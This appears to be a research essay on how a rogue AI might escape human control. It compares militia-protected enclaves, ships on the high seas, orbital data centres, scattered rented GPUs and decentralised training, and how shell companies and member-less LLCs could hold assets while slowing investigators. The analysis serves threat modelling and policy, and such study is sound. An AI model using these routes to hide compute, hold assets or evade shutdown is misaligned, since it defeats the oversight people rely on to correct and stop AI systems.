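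Some gangs moved from one protector to another. According to Karen News' *Telecom scam networks in Myawaddy Township preparing to resume operations after relocation* (2026), they went to DKBA territory in the same township when the Karen National Union, a rebel group, cracked down on them in one village. Some of the new buildings there were ready about a month after construction began.

Cambodia acted against cyberscam sites after foreign pressure reached its elite. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the founder of the conglomerate Prince Group and a former adviser to the prime minister, and moved to seize bitcoin worth about $15 billion. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China. AFP's *Cambodia Shuts Over 700 Cyberscam Locations* (2026) reports the government's count of nearly 30,000 arrests, including those of 15 senior officials and law enforcement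 officers. Official totals for the number of sites vary, and ETV Bharat's *Cambodia Freezes $300 Million Of Cyber Fraud Gangs, Deports Thousands* (2026) reports one of 624.

By September, Cambodia had frozen $300 million, about nine days of the industry's estimated revenue. It later announced that it had seized $1 billion from a single network, about a month's revenue. Outside experts agree that most large compounds have closed. One of them, the anti-trafficking consultant Mark Taylor, told Wu that the government had done comparatively little against the criminal organisations or the elites who profited (*Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds*). The government says that scammers now work from rented rooms, cars and coffee shops. Other scammers have set up in Sri Lanka and Madagascar, Goldstein reports.

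Sanctions worked unevenly because the protectors had different things to lose. Cambodia sells a large share of its exports to the United States and needs access to dollar banking. Saw Chit Thu, whom Britain sanctioned in 2023 and the United States in 2025, still has influence in Shwe Kokko, according to MGR Online. *แก๊งสแกมเมอร์เร่งย้ายฐานจากชายแดนขยับลึกเข้าป่าหลบสายตา หลังรัฐบาลพม่ากดดันปราบปราม*, also from MGR Online, says that Myanmar's government invited leaders of the militias protecting the scammers to the capital for peace talks. The government is fighting a civil war, and the militias' loyalty matters more to it than the fraud.

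China got faster results in Kokang, a region of northern Myanmar on the Chinese border, where allied militia families ran compounds that defrauded Chinese citizens. In late 2023 Beijing issued warrants for some of the families' leaders and, by most accounts, did little to restrain a rebel army that attacked them. The rebels captured the regional capital in January 2024, and China executed 11 members of one family's criminal group two years later. The compounds lost their haven within months of China turning against them, although many gangs moved to the Thai border.

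### What a rogue AI could supply

| Case | People on the ground | Local partner | Foreign power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras, 1911 | Hundreds of fighters | Exiled president | United States helped | Land and tax privileges |
| Comoros, 1978 | About 50 mercenaries | Exiled president | South Africa paid; France tolerated | Influence for 11 years |
| Equatorial Guinea, 2004 | Nearly 70, plus an advance party | Exiled politician | Neighbours intervened | Arrests |
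| Guinea-Bissau, 2000s onwards | Traffickers' agents | Military officers | None | Protection, with some arrests |
| Central African Republic, 2018 onwards | 1,000–2,000 fighters | Sitting president | Russia | Gold mine and lasting influence |
| Myanmar border, 2017 onwards | Syndicate staff and militias | Militia commanders | None openly | Some sites destroyed, others moved |

It is easiest to imagine an AI providing the financing. Zemurray's $500,000 would be roughly $17 million today. No AI agent is publicly known to have earned anything close to that, but one able to steal cryptocurrency as North Korea's hackers do could afford it many times over. An AI could also plan the operation, forge documents and negotiate by message around the clock.

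The AI would have to hire everyone who carries a gun or repairs a server. Shulman thinks an AI could recruit people online under false pretences, including criminals, but he doubts that even tens of billions in stolen money would build a national army. The scam industry gives some support to his view that online recruitment is possible. *The Irrawaddy* found more than 9,300 recruitment adverts, one of them seeking 100 workers for a new centre at about $600 a month. But those recruits work under managers who supervise them in person. An AI would depend on its own human managers, any of whom could steal from it or betray it to the police. An intelligence service can also learn of a plan that many hired men know about, as happened with the 2004 plot.

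A local partner would be harder to find, because most of the successful captors already knew theirs. Christmas had run the Honduran police during Bonilla's first presidency. An AI might pose as a foreign investor so that it wouldn't have to persuade anyone to trust a machine. The support of a great power would be the hardest to get. US help decided the outcome in Honduras, and France ended Denard's last coup as soon as it chose to. If a rogue AI revealed itself, those powers would probably unite against its host, but it could hardly ask for their support while staying hidden.

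Renting an enclave from a militia therefore looks more feasible than capturing a government, since the deal requires neither ideology nor a patron. But this would suit an AI less well than it suits scammers. When Myanmar's forces raided a hidden call centre in October 2026, they took 99 people, 13 computers and 193 phones, according to Chiang Rai Times' *Myanmar Military Takes Down Chinese Scam Call Center*. A gang can replace that equipment within days. An AI that lost thousands of chips would find few sellers willing to replace them, though copies of its weights could survive elsewhere. The militia might also change sides, as the Border Guard Force did when it joined the army's operation against compounds that had run for years on its land.

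## Can computing be put beyond every state's territory?

A militia can evict a rogue AI it hosts and a friendly president can lose power, so the AI might prefer to have no host. It could try to run on computers in international waters or Earth orbit, or on private machines so scattered that no government has more than a few of them on its soil.

### Ships and platforms

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the sea by distance from land. A coastal state has sovereignty out to 12 nautical miles. It also has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and commercial installations from there to 200 nautical miles, so a data centre on a platform in that zone would need the state's permission. The high seas, about 60% of the ocean, lie beyond that, and no state may claim them. States are free to build there, but an artificial island has no territorial waters of its own.

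A ship on the high seas is normally under the sole jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registers it. Each country sets its own conditions for registration, and open registries accept ships whose owners have no other tie to the country. Three of them, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, register nearly half of the world's merchant shipping by carrying capacity. The Convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled in 1999, in a dispute over the tanker *Saiga*, that other states can't disregard a flag because they think the link is weak. A rogue AI's front company could therefore choose which government has authority over its ship.

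That government might not protect the ship for long. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries. Liberia and Panama agreed in 2004 that American forces may board their ships on suspicion of carrying weapons of mass destruction if their governments don't answer a request within two hours. They could sign a similar agreement about rogue AI. A ship with no flag has even less protection, because any country's warship may board it. The Convention also lets affected states board ships that make unauthorised broadcasts, a rule aimed at the pirate radio stations that anchored off Europe in the 1960s. That rule covers only radio and television for the general public, so governments would need a new one for AI.

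Powering and cooling a data centre at sea is fairly easy. Large cruise ships already generate several times the 10 MW of the example site, and seawater can cool the chips. The site would burn 60,000 litres of diesel a day, so a tanker carrying 20,000 tonnes could supply it for about a year. The data link is the weak point, because an undersea cable has to come ashore somewhere and a satellite link needs an operator willing to keep it on. Myanmar's scam syndicates lost satellite links when the operator cut them off.

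Existing underwater and floating data centre projects are close to land. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland. When it raised them two years later, they had failed at an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, but Microsoft has since ended the project. The Chinese company Highlander has built the first part of a 24 MW underwater data centre near Shanghai that runs mostly on offshore wind. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and a Turkish-owned partner, Kinetics, agreed in 2025 to convert a ship into a floating data centre of 20–73 MW, which they hoped to moor near a port and open in 2027. The country next to each of these sites can cut the site's cables or board it without anyone else's permission.

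### The rise and fall of HavenCo

HavenCo, a company founded in 2000, tried to sell computing that no government could reach. Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, reconstructed its history from company documents, British archives and the founders' accounts. The company was based on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. A British court acquitted him of firearms charges in 1968 because the platform stood outside British waters, which then extended three miles. Britain widened its waters to 12 miles in 1987, and no government recognises Sealand as a state.

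HavenCo's founders, the programmers Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, had met on the Caribbean island of Anguilla. They rejected it as a base because it banned gambling and pornography and its courts could shut a company down. On Sealand they planned to rent servers to customers who wanted to keep data away from foreign courts, but would not accept spammers, hackers, money launderers or child pornography. They forecast revenue of up to $65 million in the third year. They promised armed guards and server rooms full of nitrogen, which intruders could enter only with breathing equipment. As a last resort, the company would accept British law and become an ordinary hosting business.

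HavenCo attracted about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. Its server rooms were largely empty and were never filled with nitrogen. The firm that provided service over the fibre-optic cable to England went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The satellite link HavenCo used instead carried 128 kilobits a second, so a 500-gigabyte model file would take about a year to arrive. Lackey estimated that HavenCo's hosting cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land.

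HavenCo's business plan had described a broken contract as the only risk from Sealand, and an unlikely one because the company would control the platform once it had moved in. In 2002 Sealand's Bates family turned down a customer who wanted to stream films without the studios' permission, because they feared that the United States would press Britain to act. That November they agreed to take over and restructure HavenCo. By Lackey's account, they broke the agreement within days, locked him out and left large debts to him unpaid. Bates's son Michael disputes this and says he also put a great deal into the company and got almost nothing back. The new management banned copyright infringement and pornography that would be illegal in the European Union. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

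Earlier legal scholars had emphasised that governments could control HavenCo through its banks and internet providers. Grimmelmann agrees but also finds that few customers needed the service. A company that moved its email to Sealand still had to obey the courts wherever it did business, and a judge could jail its executives until they produced the messages. Gambling firms had to set up a local company to take payments in a country, and they usually rented servers there too. Criminals could rent a server elsewhere with a stolen credit card. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much, as it had no independent court to turn to when its host changed its mind.

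A rogue AI would gain more than HavenCo's customers did from keeping its machines out of reach, because it has no executives for a judge to jail. But it would still need payments from people on land and a crew who didn't betray it. Even Sealand relied on Britain, despite claiming independence from it. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a British rescue helicopter and a fire-fighting tug came to help.

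### Who controls a satellite?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. States must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space, and a launching state is liable for damage its satellites cause to other countries. "Launching state" includes the country that arranges the launch and the country whose territory or facility the rocket uses, so several governments can be liable for one satellite, and each has a reason to ask what is on board.

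Operators need national licences too. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio links. In January 2018, the start-up Swarm Technologies launched four very small satellites on an Indian rocket, although the FCC had refused permission because they might be too hard to track. The FCC fined the company $900,000. Operators can look for a more accommodating government, much as shipowners do. In 2021, for example, Rwanda asked the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies to reserve some for a network of more than 300,000 satellites.

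Rwanda has no rockets, though. The United States and China made more than four-fifths of the world's orbital launches in 2025. North Korea and Iran can reach orbit, but their heaviest known payloads weigh around 300 kilograms. SpaceX hopes to get 100 kilowatts of computing from each tonne of satellite. Even at that ratio, a 300-kilogram satellite would power only three of the eight-chip servers described earlier.

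### Data centres in orbit

The first AI satellites are small. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched one that weighed about 60 kilograms and carried a single Nvidia H100 chip. At SpaceX's advertised price for shared launches that year, about $6,500 a kilogram, the launch would have cost about $390,000. Google's Project Suncatcher is a plan for groups of solar-powered satellites that would fly close together and exchange data by laser. Its researchers calculated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before the cost of launching such a system roughly matched the energy costs of a data centre on the ground, which they thought might happen by the mid-2030s. According to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026), both companies have now launched experimental AI satellites.

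SpaceX has a far larger plan, called Starmind. In January 2026 it applied to the FCC for a licence to operate up to a million computing satellites, and the FCC approved the application on 25 November. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* reports that SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, or lose the licence. SpaceX hopes to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes satellites 70–75 metres across, with solar panels that produce up to 250 kilowatts.

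In a vacuum, a satellite can get rid of heat only by radiating it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds

P = 2 × ε × σ × A × T^4

where A is the panel's area, T its temperature in kelvins, σ a physical constant (5.67 × 10^−8) and ε a measure of how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good coating. New Atlas gives an area of 110 square metres. At 60 °C, or 333 kelvins, such a panel could shed about 140 kilowatts, ignoring the heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth. A satellite with this radiator would therefore have to run much hotter or use far less than its peak power. At 140 kilowatts each, about 70 satellites would match the 10 MW site.

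Those satellites would weigh 100 tonnes at SpaceX's target ratio. Launching them would cost around $150 million at $1,500 a kilogram, a common estimate for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, or $20 million at Google's threshold. The chips for such a site cost about $250 million, so the launch would not be unreasonably expensive even now. But a haven on land could run on diesel for nearly seven years for $150 million, and its technicians could replace failed chips.

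In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) doubts that SpaceX will get beyond a pilot fleet. SpaceX's goal of a million satellites would take thousands of launches a year, whereas regulators have approved or cleared about 145 for its Starship rocket, which has reached orbit twice. Canales discloses that he used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the plan. Even if he is right, a pilot fleet of a hundred satellites would have more power than the example site.

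Putting computing in orbit therefore concentrates control over it. The US government could order SpaceX to stop a satellite's computers, and the satellite's course would be public, since radar networks track much smaller objects. Starmind's traffic would pass through SpaceX's Starlink network. Carroll, the editor of *Converge! Network Digest*, reported in May 2026 that Starcloud, a competitor, would also rely on SpaceX by using Starlink's laser links.

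A rogue AI might break into the operator's control system and change the codes that the satellites accept, and nobody could then unplug the computers by hand. The operator could still refuse to relay the satellites' traffic, and governments could jam their radios or close the ground stations that answered them. Air resistance would eventually bring down satellites in low orbits, but at the higher altitudes in SpaceX's plan that could take centuries. The AI's computers would be hard to destroy, but it would have few ways to use them to influence anything on Earth.

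### Running a model on scattered machines

An AI could also avoid having a single location by dividing itself among other people's computers. A language model's layers run one after another, so one machine can hold the first few and send its results over the internet to a machine holding the next few, and so on until the last machine produces a token. Researchers showed in 2022, with software called Petals, that volunteers could run a 176-billion-parameter model this way at about one token a second.

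A gaming computer with a good graphics card has about 24 gigabytes of fast memory, so at least 21 of them would be needed to hold a 500-gigabyte model. If passing work from one computer to the next takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes about a second and a 1,000-token answer about 17 minutes. A data centre would produce the same answer in well under a minute. More bandwidth would hardly help, since each message is small and the delay comes mostly from distance and network equipment. The chain can work on many answers at once, so its total output can be respectable, but every agent using it would be very slow. Each time an owner switched off a computer, the network would have to find a replacement and rebuild the working memory that computer had held.

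A rogue AI could avoid most of this by renting whole servers or by using a smaller model that fits on one graphics card. It would have to give up some ability for a chance to hide on ordinary computers.

### Training over the internet

Training is much harder to scatter. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the weights and then share it with all the others, several times a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this means on a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second. To train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, each machine would have to send and receive a correction for every parameter, at 32 bits each. One such exchange takes

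2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

and the training takes about 235,000 of them, or some 5,000 years.

Developers have found ways to send much less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results, which cuts traffic by up to a factor of 500. The machines can also round off their corrections or send only the largest ones. These savings result in a worse model for the same amount of computation. According to Epoch AI, splitting training across eight groups of machines instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single data centre. Another approach splits the model's layers between machines, as can also be done when running a model. This becomes relatively more efficient as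 models grow, because computation increases faster than traffic.

The largest runs so far are still small.

| Training run or network | Operations |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B, trained over the internet and finished in 2026 | About 5 × 10^23 |
| Folding@home, a volunteer science project, at its peak speed for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 |
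| The 10 MW site for one year | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI found that the largest active network in late 2025, Templar, sustained 9 × 10^17 operations a second, less than two-fifths of the speed assumed for the 10 MW site. At that speed, it would take about 18 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. The computation used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier runs, so decentralised runs would catch up in five or six years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts they will, because the networks would need to attract an enormous number of chips. Using Folding@home and the Bitcoin network as guides, it estimates that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

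Large companies are also learning to train across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a single 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A government would have little trouble finding data centres of that size. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training by communities of volunteers, which threatens the usual approach to regulating AI because that approach relies on training happening in large, easily detected data centres that belong to a few companies.

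### The market for rented chips

Several online marketplaces let owners of spare chips rent them out to strangers. Vast AI, one of the best known, has advertised more than 10,000 chips, from gaming cards to H100 servers. Salad rents out gamers' computers while they aren't playing and claims to have tens of thousands active each day. Akash, which uses its own cryptocurrency, had several hundred chips in 2025. Nobody audits these figures, and some have been badly wrong. In April 2024 IO Net, which also pays chip owners in cryptocurrency, tightened its security after people connected large numbers of fake machines. Its count of active chips fell from about 600,000 to 10,000, although the company blamed part of the fall on owners who hadn't installed an update.

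An H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent on such markets in 2025, so an eight-chip server cost about $140,000 a year. If it ran 20 agents, as estimated for the 10 MW site, each would have to earn about $135 a week to cover its rent. The blog-writing agent that reportedly made $200 in a week would have had a little left over. Matching the whole site would take about 6,000 H100s, which would cost about $105 million a year to rent and take up much of what these markets offer, so they suit a few hundred agents better than tens of thousands.

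A computing marketplace run by an ordinary company can cut off a customer as quickly as a cloud company can. A cryptocurrency-based network may have no central office that can do so, but its software has developers, and its coins need exchanges to convert them into ordinary money. Every chip also sits in somebody's home or data centre. A graphics card in a Munich flat is under German law, and the Bavarian police can seize it with an ordinary warrant. A ship on the high seas may be out of reach of every police force except its flag state's. Machines scattered across many countries are all within reach of some police force, but each force can remove only a few, and the AI can replace those before the next country acts. The Conficker worm, which infected millions of computers in about 190 countries from 2008, survived on many of them for years after experts had learned how to remove it.

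### Comparing the sea, orbit and private machines

| | Capacity a rogue AI might get today | Dependence on suppliers | Ease of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Highest: one hull could hold 10 MW or more | Medium: fuel, crew, spare parts and a satellite link | Medium: the flag state can act or give another state's navy permission |
| Orbit | Lowest: a few experimental satellites | Highest: a rocket, a licence and a network, often from one company | Easiest, unless the operator loses control |
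| Private machines | Medium: thousands of chips with slow links | Lowest: many interchangeable owners | Hardest: many police forces must act at about the same time |

A ship would best suit a rogue AI that needed thousands of chips to work closely together, but it would also be the most expensive option to lose, and its owner would have to replace both the ship and the chips. Private machines suit an AI that can tolerate slow links or a smaller model, and losing any one of them would barely affect it. An AI could also use both, running its most capable copies on the ship and storing its weights on hidden machines on land.

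For now, putting computers in space gives a rogue AI less independence than renting them from a stranger in a city such as Munich. That could change by the mid-2030s if SpaceX launches even a small part of its planned fleet of computing satellites. A rogue AI that took over those satellites would have far more computing power than it could hide on land.

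## How could an AI hold assets in several countries?

Whether a rogue AI runs in a warehouse, on a ship or on strangers' graphics cards, somebody has to own or rent the machines. An AI cannot do this in its own name, because the law treats it as property. But it might act through a company, and a company in one country can own companies in others.

### Why an AI would want a company

The law divides the world into persons, who have rights and duties, and objects, which persons own. Companies, municipalities and even ships can be legal persons, as Liebman (2026) notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, but software does not qualify. Nobody can sue a robot, so anyone injured by one has to sue a person instead, as Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot*. Because an AI isn't a legal person, it also can't buy a building, sign a lease that a court would enforce or open a bank account. Alexander,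 Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that the division between persons and objects suits increasingly independent systems badly, but it remains the law.

An AI could lie about what it is. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, points out in *Autonomous Organizations* that nobody in the United States checks birth certificates when recording property deeds. But in a dispute, the other side could show that the buyer did not exist. A company does exist in law, so it can own things, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its suppliers also expect to deal by email with people they never meet. A company, trust or foundation that gives legal standing to something that has none is called an entity wrapper.

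The wrapper also makes the AI easier to act against in some ways. A government can fine a company, freeze its bank account or dissolve it, and a creditor can take it to court.

### Can a company have no people in it?

The simplest way for an AI to hold assets is through a company whose human owner does whatever the AI suggests, but the AI then depends on that person's loyalty. Bayern (2019) argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that American law already allows a company with no owner.

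His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in a private operating agreement. One person founds the company and adopts an agreement under which the company does what a piece of software decides. The founder transfers the relevant equipment and intellectual property to the company, then withdraws. If the company survives the founder's departure, the software's decisions have legal effect and no person inside the company can overrule them.

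Whether the company survives depends on the rules for dissolving it. Under the model statute on which more than 20 states have based their laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set by the agreement. Legislators wrote such rules for ordinary situations, such as the death of a sole owner, but Bayern noticed that they could also allow an autonomous company with no members.

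Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, disputes this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). By Bayern's account, Scherer relies heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so on Scherer's view it stops being an LLC once the last member leaves. He also thinks judges would reject a result so far from anything the legislature intended. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law expressly lets a company continue for a time without members. He adds that even after dissolution, the company would continue through a winding-up period, which can last for years and which non-members can manage.

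Bayern's reading of the statutes' text is more convincing than Scherer's, but his confidence about judges seems less justified. He asks what a court would gain by undoing a robot's $350,000 purchase of a house months after the sale, and who would have the right to complain. His examples are harmless businesses, though. A judge who learned that a company was paying for the servers of an AI that attacked hospitals would have a strong reason to adopt Scherer's reading, and a state attorney general would have the right to ask the court to do so.

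The dispute matters less than it seems to, because Bayern describes ways to get nearly the same result with members. Two companies can own each other. An operating agreement can require 990 of 1,000 scattered members to agree to any change. Someone can also name a false member, since operating agreements are private and most states do not ask to see them. Bayern also needs only one state to accept his reading, because under the American internal affairs doctrine, courts elsewhere apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is run. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says that the number of jurisdictions is one reason regulators would find such companies very hard to prevent.

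### LoPucki's warning

Bayern presents software-run companies as a useful innovation. Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts most of Bayern's legal argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) but finds it alarming. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Software can't be arrested and doesn't fear prison, and a company would let it trade without revealing that it is software.

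LoPucki argues that software control of companies is hard to prevent partly because American states compete for registration fees. A state that asked difficult questions would lose business to one that did not, and an existing company can move its registration to another jurisdiction. Most states also don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't enforce a ban on software control. He concludes that it is virtually impossible for any one government to regulate such companies.

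LoPucki also compared company law in eight places outside the United States: Britain, Germany, Switzerland, the Cayman Islands, Japan, India, China and a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. None allowed a company without members or shareholders, but all let one company own another, and only Britain and Switzerland clearly prohibited two companies from owning each other. Five required corporate owners to appoint a human representative. He thought that, except in Switzerland and China, this person could be a hired agent who followed instructions and whom the owners could replace at will.

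His survey suggests that the United States is unusually permissive, but that an AI could manage almost anywhere by paying a few people to sign forms. Those people are a weakness for an AI in hiding, because each of them knows something about the company and the police can question them.

### What the courts have decided

Bayern's 2019 essay cites no court decision on a company that has no members and is run by software, and courts appear not to have ruled on one since. The closest rulings concern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members typically vote with digital tokens and whose rules are partly written into software on a blockchain.

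In 2023 a federal court in California ordered one of these, Ooki DAO, to pay about $640,000 for running an illegal trading business. Ooki DAO had never registered as a company, and its founders had hoped that decentralising it would put it out of regulators' reach. The judge treated it as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together, which could be sued. Ooki DAO never appeared in court, but outside groups filed briefs arguing that it couldn't be sued this way, and the judge rejected their arguments.

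A federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 about Tornado Cash, a program that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. The US Treasury had sanctioned the program. The judges held that the parts nobody could change or control were not anyone's property, so the sanctions law did not cover them. Unless Congress changes that law, the ruling leaves a gap for software that runs without an owner, although courts can still reach the servers and bank accounts it uses, because those are property.

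### Laws for organisations run by software

Some governments have passed laws to accommodate decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A 2018 Vermont law allows a company to be governed partly or wholly through blockchain technology. Wyoming went further in 2021 by allowing a DAO to register as an LLC and be managed by an algorithm, provided that the underlying code could be updated. A Wyoming DAO that takes no action for a year must dissolve. Dilendorf's *DAO Lawyers*, a law firm's guide, also describes a 90-day period after the last member leaves in which that person or their legal representative can bring in a new one. The Marshall Islands gave DAOs legal recognition in 2022.

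These laws were written for groups of human investors. According to the Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities*, none of them yet addresses an organisation with an AI making the decisions and no human members. *The Fugitive Model*, from Global Drafts, considers where a fugitive AI would incorporate. The essay finds no state that offers such systems a home but predicts that the investment will tempt some. It suggests that shutting down an incorporated AI on a foreign server could then become a diplomatic incident. This is overstated, because police with a warrant regularly seize servers that belong to foreign companies.

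The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American state legislatures that have considered or passed measures to deny AI any legal personality, though the measures differ.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars granting personhood to AI, animals, objects and "environmental elements" | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state's statutes; legislators removed the ban | Law since 2023 |
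| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the definition of a person | Passed in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026; still in the legislature in April |
| Ohio | Would deny AI personhood and bar it from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as a company executive | Pending in June 2026 |

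JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Tennessee's bill passed the legislature, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

Most of these measures would hardly hinder a rogue AI that controls a company. Liebman observes that the Idaho and Utah laws still treat corporations as persons, and an AI that controls a corporation does not need to be a person itself. Denying it personhood might even help it hide. American securities rules require any person who controls more than 5% of a public company to disclose it. LoPucki argues that software that controls such a stake would have nothing to disclose, because it is not a person.

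Ohio's bill comes closer to the problem. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that it would restrict what an AI may do, as well as deny AI personhood. California has focused on the people behind the system. Since January 2026, people sued there over harm done by an AI they developed, modified or used cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). That gives developers a reason to be careful, but it does little for the victims of an AI whose developer has vanished.

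### How a chain of companies slows an investigator

Suppose police in Country A find a suspicious cluster of AI chips in a rented building. The tenant is a local company whose registered owner is a company in Country B. The police send a formal request to B, which replies six months later that the owner is a third company, in Country C. Six months after that, C sends a registration form with the name of an agent who files papers for thousands of clients, so after a year the police still have no one to question.

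Investigators couldn't have saved time by asking B and C together, because they learned of C only from B's answer. If each foreign government gives a useful answer 70% of the time, investigators get through two links 49% of the time and four links 24% of the time. Adding another company to the chain takes days and might cost a few hundred dollars.

The chain of companies protects only what the police have not found, such as a second cluster in Country B or the account that pays for both clusters. Once the police find the machines in Country A, they can search the building and cut the power under that country's law without knowing who the ultimate owner is. American prosecutors can also bring a case against property itself, as they did with the bitcoin they tied to Cambodia's scam compounds. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that property law has long had ways to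 reassign abandoned goods whose owner nobody can trace, though he thinks self-replicating AI systems complicate these methods.

### The shell-company experiment

A shell company has no real business and exists mainly to hold assets. Firms known as corporate service providers set up shell companies for clients, usually by email. International standards require these firms to identify their clients, and the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do.

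The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 providers in over 180 countries. They published the results in 2012 and then in a 2014 book, *Global Shell Games*. They varied the emails at random. In the baseline version, the client came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In others, the client worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country, or was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism who worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned the international identification rules, and some offered to pay extra to avoid them.

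In 48% of replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Reminding providers of the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Providers replied less often to the client who looked like a terrorist financier, but some were still willing to help.

Providers in small tax havens and in poorer countries asked for identification more often than those in rich countries, including Britain and the United States. Rich countries had pressed the havens for years to tighten their rules, while being easier on their own firms.

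The researchers conducted the experiment entirely by email under invented identities, which a language model can do well and cheaply. However, they never bought a company, so a provider that asked for nothing in its first reply might have asked later. The emails are also well over a decade old, and many countries have tightened their rules since. A new company would still have to pass a bank's own checks to open an account. The results therefore show how easily a stranger could begin the process, and give an upper limit on how often one would have completed it.

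### Registers of real owners

Governments have tried to close this gap with registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported in 2022 that only about one in ten of the countries it had assessed was effective at preventing the misuse of companies.

The United States has since weakened its ownership reporting rules. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. Reporting began in 2024 and was due to cover more than 30 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. It estimated that about 12,000 companies would still have to report.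 The exemption covers the kind of company in Bayern's argument. The Act is still law, so a later administration could bring the requirement back.

European Union countries still keep registers of company owners, but fewer people can read them than before. A 2018 directive opened the registers to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that provision down because unrestricted access interfered too much with owners' privacy. Police and tax authorities kept their access. A 2024 directive also gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime, and member states had until July 2026 to apply that part. Britain still has a public register. Companies could supply names for it without proof of identity until November 2025, when new directors and controlling owners were first required to prove theirs.

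An AI's control of a company would be hard to record even in an honest ownership register, because the forms require a human being. When nobody qualifies as the owner, EU rules require the company to name a senior manager, so the entry might show a hired director who had never asked who was giving the orders. The entry would comply with the rules, and investigators would at least have someone to interview.

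### Agents with money of their own

Holding cryptocurrency requires only a secret key, so an AI can do it without a company, a bank or a register. People have given several agents cryptocurrency, but stayed involved in each case.

The best-known example of an AI with assets is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey released on social media in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Strangers then launched a joke cryptocurrency inspired by its posts, and the chatbot promoted it. The coins that supporters sent it were soon worth more than $1 million on paper. Ayrey kept control of the wallet and later set up a legal entity, a non-profit organisation, to look after the chatbot's assets.

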